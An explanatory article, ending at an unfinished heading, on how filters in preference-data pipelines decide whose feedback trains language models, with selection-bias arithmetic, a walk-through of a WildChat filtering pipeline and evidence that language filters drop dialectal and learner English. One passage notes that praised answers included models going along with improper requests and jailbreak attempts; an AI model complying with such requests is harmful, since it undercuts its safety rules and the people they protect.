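# Heuristic filters that decide whose feedback counts in model training

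## What a feedback filter is and how it can change the result

A feedback filter is a rule or model that selects which users, conversations or judgments a developer keeps when training a language model on people's reactions to its answers. Typical filters keep only conversations in one language, drop people with very few or very many conversations, or remove accounts that look automated. Developers use them because raw feedback contains a lot of junk. But people who differ in language or habits may also differ in what they want from a chatbot, so a rule meant to clean the data can change whose preferences the model learns.

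### How feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it began with George W. Bush and then moved on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Developers make such a model usable through further training, called post-training, which uses example instructions with good answers, problems whose answers a computer can check, and people's preferences. According to Lambert, the preference part is largely about style and about tastes that are hard to quantify. Users can reasonably disagree on those, so who supplies the feedback matters more there than in arithmetic.

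The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a number that predicts how much people would like it. A popular choice for this step is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

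P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

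*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to pursue the same underlying goal as RLHF without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Each answer's score is implicit in how much more or less probable the answer has become since training began.

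Either way, training optimizes an average over the pairs in the dataset. A discarded pair adds nothing to that average, so if a filter discards all of a person's pairs, that person has no direct influence on training.

### Paid raters, real users and two levels of filter

Much preference data comes from paid raters, who read prompts that someone else chose and mark the better of two responses. An in-the-wild conversation is an exchange between a chatbot and someone using it for their own purposes. These users and their requests are more varied, but few users state a preference outright, so researchers have to infer it from what the users type next.

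Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort user messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% moved on to a new request, and 26.5% repeated an earlier request with some feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. One user who asked for a 2,000-word essay came back with "i said 2000 + word". To turn such a message into a preference pair, they had a model rewrite its first answer in light of the complaint, then marked the rewrite as preferred over the original.

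The source of the conversations already affects who is in them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared WildChat with LMSYS-chat-1M, another large public dataset. WildChat's users got free access to a GPT model in exchange for their logs, and mostly brought everyday tasks. LMSYS drew on Chatbot Arena, a site people visit to test models against each other. Its conversations are shorter and include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

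Filters act at one of two levels. A user-level filter keeps or drops everything a person contributed, while a record-level filter keeps or drops single messages, conversations or preference pairs. Jin and colleagues used both kinds, for instance dropping users with fewer than three conversations and dropping pairs whose two answers scored too far apart. When a user-level filter removes someone, the number of users in the data falls. Losses from a record-level filter are easier to miss, because it can remove nine tenths of what someone contributed and still leave that person in the count.

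Much of the feedback that filters remove should be removed because it is spam, careless or malicious. Even praise is a poor guide to which answers to reward. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and the examples they read included users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many such prompts were attempts to get the model to ignore its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would train the model to comply with some of these requests.

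Filtering also improved measured performance. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on rewrites without quality filtering, it gained 2.5 points on their test with real users' requests and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. When a reward model filtered the rewrites, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. However, AI judges did the scoring and the 100 test users all had at least ten conversations, so this is weak evidence about how the model serves people who use it rarely. The researchers count low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise. Some of those misaligned signals will be vandalism, but others may come from people with unusual tastes.

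### Who is missing before any filter runs

People who never use a chatbot leave no conversations to filter, and the developers' terms exclude many people who do. Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026), but users can refuse. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and by default it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. Anthropic trains on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans if the user allows it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*; Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that this setting had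 changed from opt-in to opt-out. By default, Anthropic does not train on data from business, government and API customers, according to its page of the same title for commercial products. Google trains on consumer Gemini chats when the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and it promises business, education and public-sector customers of its Workspace software that it will not train on their prompts without permission. At OpenAI, pressing the thumbs up or thumbs down button can send the whole conversation to training even after the user has opted out. Anthropic may also train on conversations that commercial users rate, but Google does not use Workspace ratings to train the generative models behind Workspace. So a person who uses these systems only through an employer's account probably contributes nothing, or contributes only when an answer is good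 or bad enough to make them rate it.

### When a filter changes the answer

None of these losses has to distort anything. Whether they do depends on a single relationship. Let S = 1 for a person whose feedback survives and S = 0 for everyone else, and let r be some preference, for example r = 1 for people who like short answers and r = 0 for people who don't. Then the gap between the average preference in the kept data and the average preference in the whole population is

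E[r | S=1] − E[r] = Cov(S, r) / P(S=1)

E means an average, P(S=1) is the share of people who survive, and Cov(S, r) is the covariance, which measures how much survival and the preference rise and fall together. By definition, Cov(S, r) = E[S·r] − E[S]·E[r]. Because S is only ever 0 or 1, E[S] is P(S=1) and E[S·r] is P(S=1) · E[r | S=1]. Substituting these, factoring out P(S=1) and dividing both sides by it gives the formula.

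If passing the filter is unrelated to the preference, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however many people the filter discards. But a filter that discards relatively few people can still distort the result if the two are related.

Suppose 55% of users prefer short answers, and a filter keeps 10% of them and 20% of everybody else. Out of 1,000 users, it keeps 55 of the 550 who prefer short answers and 90 of the other 450. Those 55 are 38% of the 145 users kept, so the majority who preferred short answers has become a minority. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is about −0.025, and dividing it by the share of users kept, 0.145, gives a shift of about −17 percentage points.

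The same population under other selection rates (the share of each group that survives) looks like this:

| Kept, of those who prefer short answers | Kept, of the rest | Users discarded | Kept data preferring short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 55% |
| 10% | 20% | 85.5% | 38% |
| 50% | 100% | 27.5% | 38% |
| 80% | 100% | 11% | 49% |

Only the ratio between the two groups' selection rates affects the last column. Keeping 10% of one group and 20% of the other has the same effect as keeping 50% and 100%, although the first filter discards most users and the second about a quarter. With a 55% majority, the result flips once the majority's selection rate drops below roughly 82% of the other group's. If a developer reports only that a filter "removed 11% of users", readers can't work out this ratio or tell whether the result flipped.

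The selection rates here are made up, but users really do split over length. In a random subset of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues estimated that 36% preferred concise answers, 49.9% preferred expansive ones and the rest had no clear preference. (A language model inferred these preferences from the users' chat histories, so the figures are approximate.)

Statisticians know the formula in a slightly different form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error of a self-selected sample as a product:

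error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is how much the quantity varies from person to person. Substituting ρ · σ · √(f(1 − f)) for the covariance turns one formula into the other. In the example, a fairly weak correlation of about −0.14 moved the result by 17 points.

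Collecting more feedback through the same filter does not correct the result. Ten million users would still yield 38%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Using survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng calculated that slight self-selection can make a sample of about two million voters no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the identity to machine learning and repeats the warning that more data cannot make up for biased selection.

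*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of Indian adults with official records of first COVID-19 vaccinations. Both surveys overestimated uptake. The larger one, with a median sample of 25,000 people, was off by 37% on average, while the smaller and more carefully designed one, with 2,700, was off by 14%. Developers rarely have comparable records of what users want, so a similar error in a preference dataset could go unnoticed for a long time.

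The formula also doesn't specify which population E[r] is averaged over. If the developer means users whose terms permit training, only the filters can introduce bias. If the developer means everyone the model will affect, then S = 0 for business accounts, people who opted out and people who never signed up, so the sample can still be skewed even if the filter treats the remaining users evenly.

Training can then enlarge the error. Suppose a prompt has one short and one long answer, and the starting model produces each half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% majority gives the short answer a score 0.20 higher than the long one. In the filtered data, where 38% prefer the short answer, its score is 0.49 lower. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues give for the training problem, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled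 so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With β = 0.1, the model trained on everyone's feedback gives the short answer 88% of the time, while the model trained on the filtered data gives it less than 1% of the time. A real run, with thousands of prompts and a stop before the optimum, would not produce those exact figures, but it can still turn a 17-point difference in opinion into a much larger difference in behavior, because training rewards whichever answer scores higher.

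One way to reduce this effect is to stop averaging preferences across all users. Jin and colleagues put a short summary of each user's preferences next to the prompt during training, so the model can learn to adjust the length of its answers to each person. But it can still learn what each kind of user wants only from people whose feedback passed the filter.

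## A published filtering pipeline, from a million conversations to 1,268 users

Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University published the filters they ran on WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations, including the exact thresholds. After filtering, they trained on feedback from 1,268 users. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but together they removed more than 99% of the dataset's users.

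### Where the conversations came from

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the *WildChat* data from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024 by running two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and demos. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but to use either one, they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm in a second window that it "may be published or shared".

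The two services logged 2.7 million turns (a turn is one user message plus the reply). Because users had no accounts, the researchers reconstructed conversations by matching the earlier messages, IP address and browser information sent with each request. Some users' addresses changed partway through a conversation, so the researchers relaxed the address match where necessary. They set aside 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses. The public data contains only hashed IP addresses, scrambled versions that can still be used to identify conversations from the same address.

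Researchers usually treat each of these addresses as one WildChat user, but someone who switches from home Wi-Fi to a phone may look like two people, and everyone in an office may look like one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of a later and larger WildChat release, tried to exclude shared networks by dropping addresses with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, but the researchers still treat their user-level results with caution.

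WildChat was also an unusual sample before filtering. Zhao and colleagues think that most of its users had some connection to the IT community, because of where the chatbots were hosted, and that links on Reddit brought in people from particular forums. They suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make on a site that requires registration. Together, two automated toxicity detectors flagged 10.5% of user messages, and one of them flagged mostly sexual content.

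### The nine filters

Jin and colleagues applied six filters to users and conversations, then three more to the preference pairs that they made from the remaining data.

| What the filter keeps | Level | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | Record | Only general data quality and relevance |
| Prompts that don't use a Midjourney template | Record | Only general data quality and relevance |
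| Users with at least 3 conversations | User | Enough context to infer what the user prefers |
| Users with at most 100 conversations | User | Heavier use often means program-generated, low-quality instructions |
| Conversations of at most 10 turns | Record | Task focus and coherence |
| Users who give meaningful feedback, according to a language model | User | Only general data quality and relevance |
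| Pairs whose rejected answer has a length of at least 1,878 | Record | Unclear prompts tend to produce short, uninformative answers |
| Pairs whose rejected answer has a reward of at least −1 | Record | A minimum standard of quality |
| Pairs whose two rewards differ by at most 1 | Record | Large gaps often come from ambiguous prompts |

Midjourney is an image generator, and the template is a block of text that many people pasted into the chatbot to make it write image prompts. The last three filters come from an earlier method called RIP, and the rewards come from a model called Athene-RM-8B.

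The check for meaningful feedback is the hardest to evaluate. Jin and colleagues published their prompts for classifying messages and summarizing a user's preferences, but none for this check, so it is unclear what counted as meaningful. The check probably favored people who complain. Only about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, according to Zhao and colleagues, and a person who asks one question, likes the answer and leaves has given no written feedback. Jin and colleagues give this as the reason praise is so rare in the data.

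The order of the steps could matter too. Suppose someone had two conversations in English and five in Russian. If the language filter ran first, as it does in the published list, only the two English conversations would be left, and they would be dropped too because the minimum is three. If the count came first, the English conversations would be kept. It's unclear from the published description which step actually ran first.

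The cap of 100 conversations is based on the assumption that very heavy use is usually automated. That's often right, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes WildChat users who requested variations of the same story for months. One had more than 30 conversations about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, revising the plot a little each time. A filter based on volume can't distinguish a person like this from a script.

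A tenth filter may have run before the other nine. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) started from the standard release of WildChat-1M, which leaves out conversations that automated tools flagged as toxic. That release has 837,989 conversations, about a fifth fewer than the 1,039,785 in the original paper. If Jin and colleagues used it too, the flagged conversations were already missing from their data, and some users would have lost more than others. Gupta and colleagues found that more than a third of WildChat's English conversations involved fiction, including erotica, and people who wrote erotica presumably lost far more of their conversations than other users did.

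### What happened to the feedback that survived

After filtering, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B write new replies to fit around them, to avoid training Meta's Llama on text written by ChatGPT. The person who typed "i said 2000 + word" was complaining about an essay by ChatGPT, but in the training data the complaint follows an essay by Llama that this person never saw.

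The rewriting instructions also limited how Llama could change an answer in response to a complaint. The new answer could not be much longer unless the user explicitly asked for length, and it had to be safe even if the user wanted something else. The safety rule is easy to defend. The length rule helps keep the model from padding every answer, but it disadvantages users who want more detail and don't think to ask for it.

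A second training method generated 64 answers to a prompt and had the reward model rank them using a summary of what that user seemed to prefer. Because this method didn't depend on complaints, it could use opening requests that nobody followed up, but the prompts were still selected from a curated pool.

### How many people were left

The 1,268 users behind the rewrites are about 0.6% of WildChat's 204,736 addresses. Jin and colleagues used 80% of the dataset for training and held out the rest for evaluation. If they split it by user, they started with about 164,000 addresses and kept 0.8% of them.

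They give no count for each step, so the loss can't be assigned to any one filter. Other work on WildChat narrows it down a little. The limit of ten turns can't have removed much, since Zhao and colleagues found that only 3.7% of conversations were longer than that. For language and templates, Suh and colleagues did report what was left after every step, on both the original dataset and the later one:

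| Conversations left | WildChat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| After removing duplicates | 826,319 | 2,869,082 |
| After removing overlap with WildChat-1M | n/a | 2,110,103 |
| After keeping only English | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| After removing common templates | 301,396 | 247,830 |

The template rule covered more than Midjourney prompts. It dropped any conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the dataset. Still, 36% of the WildChat-1M conversations survived all the steps, so language and templates are unlikely to account for most of the drop to 0.6% of users. The most likely causes are the minimum of three conversations and the feedback check, because a small number of heavy users produced much of WildChat, but this is a guess. The cut-offs on preference pairs could also have removed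 users whose pairs all failed.

The same template rule removed 36% of the remaining conversations from the first dataset and 76% from the second. How much a filter removes depends on the data, so it can't be worked out from the threshold alone. Suh and colleagues report counts of conversations, which don't show how many people each step removed.

When only 0.6% of users survive the filters, a tiny difference in survival rates between groups is enough to cause bias, though the low rate alone doesn't prove it. Jin and colleagues estimated that expansive answers led concise ones by 49.9% to 36%. That lead disappears if people who like expansive answers survive at less than 72% of the rate of people who like concise ones. Survival rates of 0.5% and 0.7%, a difference of two users in every thousand, would erase it.

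### What the filtering experiment tested

The evidence for filtering is the experiment in which filtered rewrites improved the model far more than unfiltered ones. The gains given in the paper's text, 23.4 points with real users' requests and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, don't quite match its tables. In the tables, the model trained on filtered rewrites beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training, a gain of 19.5 points. With a summary of the user's preferences in the prompt, it won 54.9% of the time, a gain of 22.4 points. Its average on the standard benchmarks rose from 21.1 to 43.2, a gain of 22.1 points.

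As of January 2026, the preprint had not been revised since it was posted in September 2025. The abstract that Jin and colleagues submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contains no figures that would resolve the discrepancy. Filtering helped a great deal on either set of numbers, so the main result doesn't depend on which is correct.

However, the experiment tested only the quality filtering of the rewrites, the one step that the unfiltered version skipped. Jin and colleagues report no comparison that restored the non-English prompts, the people with one or two conversations, or the people with more than 100. The gain of roughly 20 points therefore supports checking the quality of preference pairs, but not the rules about who may contribute them.

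Two later projects didn't use some of these filters. Suh and colleagues set no minimum or maximum number of conversations per user and didn't check for feedback. They trained a model to imitate WildChat's users, then trained an assistant in conversations with that model, using other AI models to score the results. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 58% of the time. This suggests that occasional users' messages can be useful, though imitating users is different from learning from their complaints.

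*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. The method computes the probability the model assigns to each word of an old answer, then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the context. Training discourages the words that have become less probable. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects, and the method penalizes the unnecessary words. An irrelevant follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training and doesn't need to be filtered out first.

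Kleine Buening and colleagues saw mostly modest gains. Across four models, scores on AlpacaEval, one of the two standard benchmarks that Jin and colleagues used, rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points, and one model got slightly worse at difficult math and coding prompts. Jin and colleagues gained 14.3 points on AlpacaEval with filtered rewrites, but they started from a different and weaker model. Kleine Buening and colleagues' data wasn't entirely raw either, since they took about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a curated subset of WildChat, and dropped the roughly 6,000 that had no follow-up.

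### Who took part in the test

The test with real users' requests included 100 WildChat users, who each needed at least ten conversations and substantial feedback to qualify. Jin and colleagues held out each person's last five conversations and used the earlier ones as a record of what that person liked. The model under test replied to every user message in the held-out conversations, and OpenAI's o3 compared each reply with ChatGPT's original. It judged how well each of the two fitted the user's preferences and followed the request, then made an overall choice on the user's behalf.

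The minimum of ten has a practical reason, since a test of personalization needs some history to work from. But it is more than three times the minimum for training, so the test could not detect any harm to the people the activity threshold had removed. The standard benchmarks couldn't either, because they use fixed prompts and contain no information about individual users.

The judge also used the same kind of summary as the training. In both cases, a language model read the user's past messages and followed the same prompt to list up to five preferences. If these summaries tend to miss certain preferences, perhaps because people rarely put them into words, training ignores them and the test doesn't penalize the omission.

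Jin and colleagues checked the AI judge against people. Ten participants each evaluated 50 randomly chosen turns without knowing which model had written which reply, and they preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the answers improved in ways people notice. But the participants were recruited to judge on behalf of WildChat's users, and the turns came from the same test, so the comparison adds no evidence about the people the filters removed.

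## Language restrictions

Jin and colleagues' first filter keeps only English prompts. A similar rule removed roughly half of Suh and colleagues' conversations. Most of that loss is intentional, but the rule relies on a program that detects the language of each text, and the program is less accurate for some people who write in English than for others.

### How a program decides that a text is English

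A language classifier gives a text a probability for each language it knows and picks the highest. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, describe one way to do this. The program estimates how likely the text would be if its author were writing in each language, then divides the figure for English by the total for all languages:

P(English | text) = P(text | English) / sum of P(text | language) over all languages

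This version gives every language the same prior probability. The developer then keeps the text if English is the most probable language, or only if the probability of English passes a cut-off.

A probability cut-off is more likely to drop short messages, even when the best guess at their language is right. If each word is 1.5 times as likely in English as in Danish, and no other language is plausible, then after three words English is about 3.4 times as likely as Danish, a probability of 77%. After ten words it is about 58 times as likely, or 98%. A cut-off of 90% would keep the longer message and drop the shorter one, although both are in English.

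Many large projects use classifiers based on fastText. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains that fastText combines information from whole words and short sequences of characters. Slang and misspellings change both the words and the sequences.

No cut-off works equally well for every language. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tried to remove stray English from web text in other languages by dropping longer lines that the tool langid.py rated more than 70% likely to be English. They exempted Nigerian Pidgin, Scottish Gaelic, Irish Gaelic, Southern Sotho and Shona because the tool mistook too many lines in those languages for English.

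### Messages, conversations and users

Language labels can produce very different datasets depending on whether the developer applies them to single turns or whole conversations. Zhao and colleagues labeled the language of each turn in WildChat. The later release also labels each conversation with the most common language among its turns. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) used this conversation label to select English conversations. A stricter rule would also drop any conversation that contains another language, such as a translation task.

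Someone might have three conversations. The first has four messages, all in English. The second has three in English and two in Spanish, and the third has one in English and four in Spanish.

| Rule | Messages kept, out of 14 | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep English messages | 8 | 3 |
| Keep conversations that are mostly English | 9 | 2 |
| Keep conversations that are entirely English | 4 | 1 |
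| Drop users who write in three or more languages | 14 | 3 |

If the developer then requires at least three conversations per user, as Jin and colleagues did, the second and third rules remove this person completely.

Filtering by message keeps part of every conversation, but it can separate a complaint from the answer it refers to. If someone asks for a cover letter in English and then objects to it in Spanish, an English-only filter keeps the request and deletes the feedback.

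The last rule in the table comes from *Edit Recommendation*, which used it alongside the conversation labels. Several languages at one address can mean that several people share it or that one person speaks several languages, and the rule removes both.

### How much of the data is in other languages

Zhao and colleagues compared the languages in four public collections of chatbot conversations. These are shares of turns:

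| Dataset | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | Lost if only English is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.94% | 13.38% | 11.61% | 2.66% | 47.06% |
| Open Assistant | 56.02% | 4.08% | 10.25% | 17.56% | 43.98% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.00% | 2.46% | 2.77% | 2.38% | 22.00% |
| ShareGPT | 92.35% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.31% | 7.65% |

An English-only rule removes almost half of the turns in WildChat but less than a tenth of those in ShareGPT. These figures don't give the share of people excluded, because someone who writes in two languages may lose only part of their feedback, while someone who writes only in Russian loses all of it.

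Native English speakers are probably a minority of WildChat's users. Although 53% of its turns were in English, only about 27% of its IP addresses were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Turns and addresses aren't directly comparable, and other countries also have many native speakers, but people writing in a second language probably produced much of the English. Whether a language filter keeps their feedback depends on how well its classifier recognizes their English.

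### English that classifiers miss

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*. They matched 59.2 million tweets, sent from known locations in the United States in 2013, to census data and modeled which words were associated with neighborhoods of different racial makeup. They then selected tweets whose wording was strongly associated with either African American or white neighborhoods. Nearly all the tweets they checked by hand were in English, so a perfect language identification tool would have labeled almost every one as English.

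Longer tweets are easier to classify, so they sorted the tweets by length and tested 2,500 from each group at each length. The results for tweets of five words or fewer were:

| Tool | African American-aligned tweets labeled English | White-aligned tweets labeled English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 0.96 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 0.93 |
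| Twitter's own labels | 54.0% | 73.7% | 0.73 |

Among tweets longer than 15 words, every tool recognized at least 95% of each group, and Twitter's labels were slightly better for the African American-aligned tweets.

In the earlier example, a 55% majority became a minority once its selection rate fell below about 82% of the other group's. Two of the four tools have ratios below that threshold on short tweets. Whether they would reverse a real result also depends on whether the two groups want different things.

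langid.py labeled one tweet, "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. "Den" is a spelling of "then", and "finna" means "about to". "Af" and "den" are also common Danish words, which probably explains the mistake. This kind of classifier treats each clue as independent evidence, so a few misleading words can produce a wrong label with very high confidence. Raising the confidence cut-off would not have kept this tweet from being filtered out.

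In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Blodgett and O'Connor found that the language identifier langid.py labeled 13.2% of African American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues found that 13 of 16 filters for pretraining data, including language filters, were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English.

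People write more to a chatbot than in a tweet, but some feedback messages are short enough for the 2017 results to be relevant. Opening requests average 725 characters in WildChat according to Jin and colleagues, while messages that repeat a request with feedback average 272, and some are much shorter. The complaint "i said 2000 + word" has five words and symbols, which would put it in Blodgett and O'Connor's shortest group. A filter that labels each message separately is therefore least reliable on some of the messages that matter most for feedback.

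Newer tools still perform worse on informal text. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight of them on material ranging from professional translations to tweets. It used the F1 score, which combines how often a label is correct with the share of a language's texts that receive it. A perfect tool scores 100. GlotLID, the best on average, scored 93.3 on the translations and 71.8 on tweets. ConLID, designed to handle unfamiliar kinds of text, fell from 94.1 to 59.2.

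Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found the same weakness in web text. Their volunteers, mostly language researchers, labeled 373,230 lines in 109 languages. GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean translations but 68.6 on the new lines, counting only the languages it covers. Both scores weight each language equally, so they don't measure how much English a filter would lose. But the gap does show that developers shouldn't rely on a tool's score on clean text when the filter will run on chat messages.

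A general-purpose chatbot isn't an obvious replacement for GlotLID. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6, while GlotLID scored 90.6. Newer models may do better, but running one over millions of messages costs far more than running GlotLID.

Language identification tools also struggle with code-switching, or mixing languages within a conversation or sentence. Ojo and colleagues tested how often each tool's two most likely languages were both correct for sentences that mixed two. Every tool scored below 1% on sentences mixing English and Hindi, and the best score for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. The tools usually identified one of the two languages and tended to favor dominant ones such as English. An English-only filter may therefore keep many mixed messages by mistake, which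 helps the people who wrote them. Those messages would be lost if the developer also removed every conversation containing another language.

For some varieties, it isn't clear what the right label is. Nigerian Pidgin and Cameroon Pidgin take much of their vocabulary from English, but many linguists treat them as separate languages. Whether a Pidgin speaker's feedback counts as English may depend mostly on which tool the developer uses. In *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), the speech recognition model Whisper Large-v3 labeled only 9 of 114 recordings of Cameroon Pidgin as English and 93 as Yoruba or Swahili. By contrast, langid.py labeled written Nigerian Pidgin as English so often that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to exempt it.

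None of these experiments measured errors for English learners. Jin and colleagues quote a WildChat user who asked for "some promt for ask Ai to design to me wallpeper phone". If a tool was trained on edited text, its training data probably included few sentences like this, but most of the words are still recognizably English. A language filter probably keeps most of learners' long messages but is more likely to reject their short, misspelled complaints. A developer could check this by having people label a sample of the rejected messages.

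### A filter that rejects "café"

Some developers check which characters a text contains instead of using a language classifier. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark for reward models this way. They kept a prompt only if all its characters came from a short list of ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The list covers basic ASCII (the unaccented English alphabet, digits and ordinary keyboard symbols), the degree sign, Greek letters and several blocks of mathematical and scientific symbols.

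The filter drops the whole prompt "Suggest a name for my café" solely because of its last letter. The é (U+00E9) is outside basic ASCII (U+0000 to U+007F) and all the other permitted ranges. Typing it as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent mark (U+0301) doesn't help, because the accent mark isn't permitted either.

| Text | Deciding character | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for my cafe | None outside ASCII | Kept |
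| Suggest a name for my café | é (U+00E9) | Dropped |
| Don't make it so long, with a straight apostrophe | ' (U+0027) | Kept |
| Don’t make it so long, with a curly apostrophe | ’ (U+2019) | Dropped |
| Any English sentence with a smiling emoji | Emoji | Dropped |
| Hola, necesito ayuda con mi tarea | None outside ASCII | Kept |
| A message written entirely in modern Greek | Greek letters (U+0370 to U+03FF) | Kept |

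Many phones and word processors insert curly apostrophes automatically, so the same sentence could pass or fail depending on the device. The filter allows Greek letters for use in formulas, so it would keep a message written entirely in Greek. It would also keep Spanish written without accents.

Together, this filter and another that removed role-play instructions cut 1,276 of the 5,551 prompts, or 23%. Zhou and Li give no separate counts, so the number of English prompts lost to the first filter is unknown. RMGAP is a test, so its filter affects which requests developers test reward models on and removes nobody's feedback from training. The same rule in a feedback pipeline would do more damage, since people who use emoji may well prefer a different tone from people who don't.

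A developer can easily fix the problem by converting curly punctuation to straight punctuation and ignoring emoji and accents when deciding whether a text is English. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that their classifiers were more robust when text was first converted to lowercase and stripped of digits and symbols.

### Do people who use other languages want different answers?

Removing nearly half the data would do little harm to the average if everyone wanted the same things. If a filter keeps all the English feedback and nothing else, the formula from the first section simplifies to

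shift = (share of feedback not in English) × (preference among English writers − preference among everyone else)

In WildChat, 47% of turns are not in English. If 60% of the English feedback and 40% of the rest favored detailed answers, about 51% of all feedback would favor them, and keeping only English would raise that to 60%. In ShareGPT, the same gap between English and non-English feedback would shift the result by less than two points.

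*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) studied 6.9 million tweets about AI tools in 14 languages, posted up to May 2023. It scored the sentiment of each tweet from −1 to 1 and compared it with ordinary tweets in the same language. Tweets about chatbots were more positive than ordinary tweets in English (0.175 against 0.116), but more negative in Chinese (−0.095 against 0.026) and Russian (−0.040 against 0.379). In the conversations people shared, Chinese speakers mostly used ChatGPT as a substitute for a search engine, while Italian speakers more often used it for problem-solving or creative tasks.

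A person looking up a fact probably wants a shorter answer than someone writing a story, so people who use models differently could prefer different answers. But the tweets don't show which answers people preferred, and attitudes may have changed a lot since 2023.

Two datasets compare preferences across countries more directly. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Almost all the conversations were in English, so the dataset is better suited to studying differences between countries than between languages. For Community Alignment, released in 2025, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using several languages. They found that people's preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading models, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons.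 The survey finding is good evidence against a single universal taste, but it doesn't measure the gap between English writers and everyone else, because people within each country also disagree.

Jin and colleagues' estimates cover length, tone, structure and expertise for 5,000 WildChat users, but the paper reports them for all users together. Splitting them by language would be an easy way to find out how much an English-only rule changes the result.

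The way people write is a poor guide to what they want. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English rather than African American Language. A developer who guessed that these users wanted replies in their own dialect would have been wrong, and could not have learned this after filtering out their feedback.

### The case for using one language

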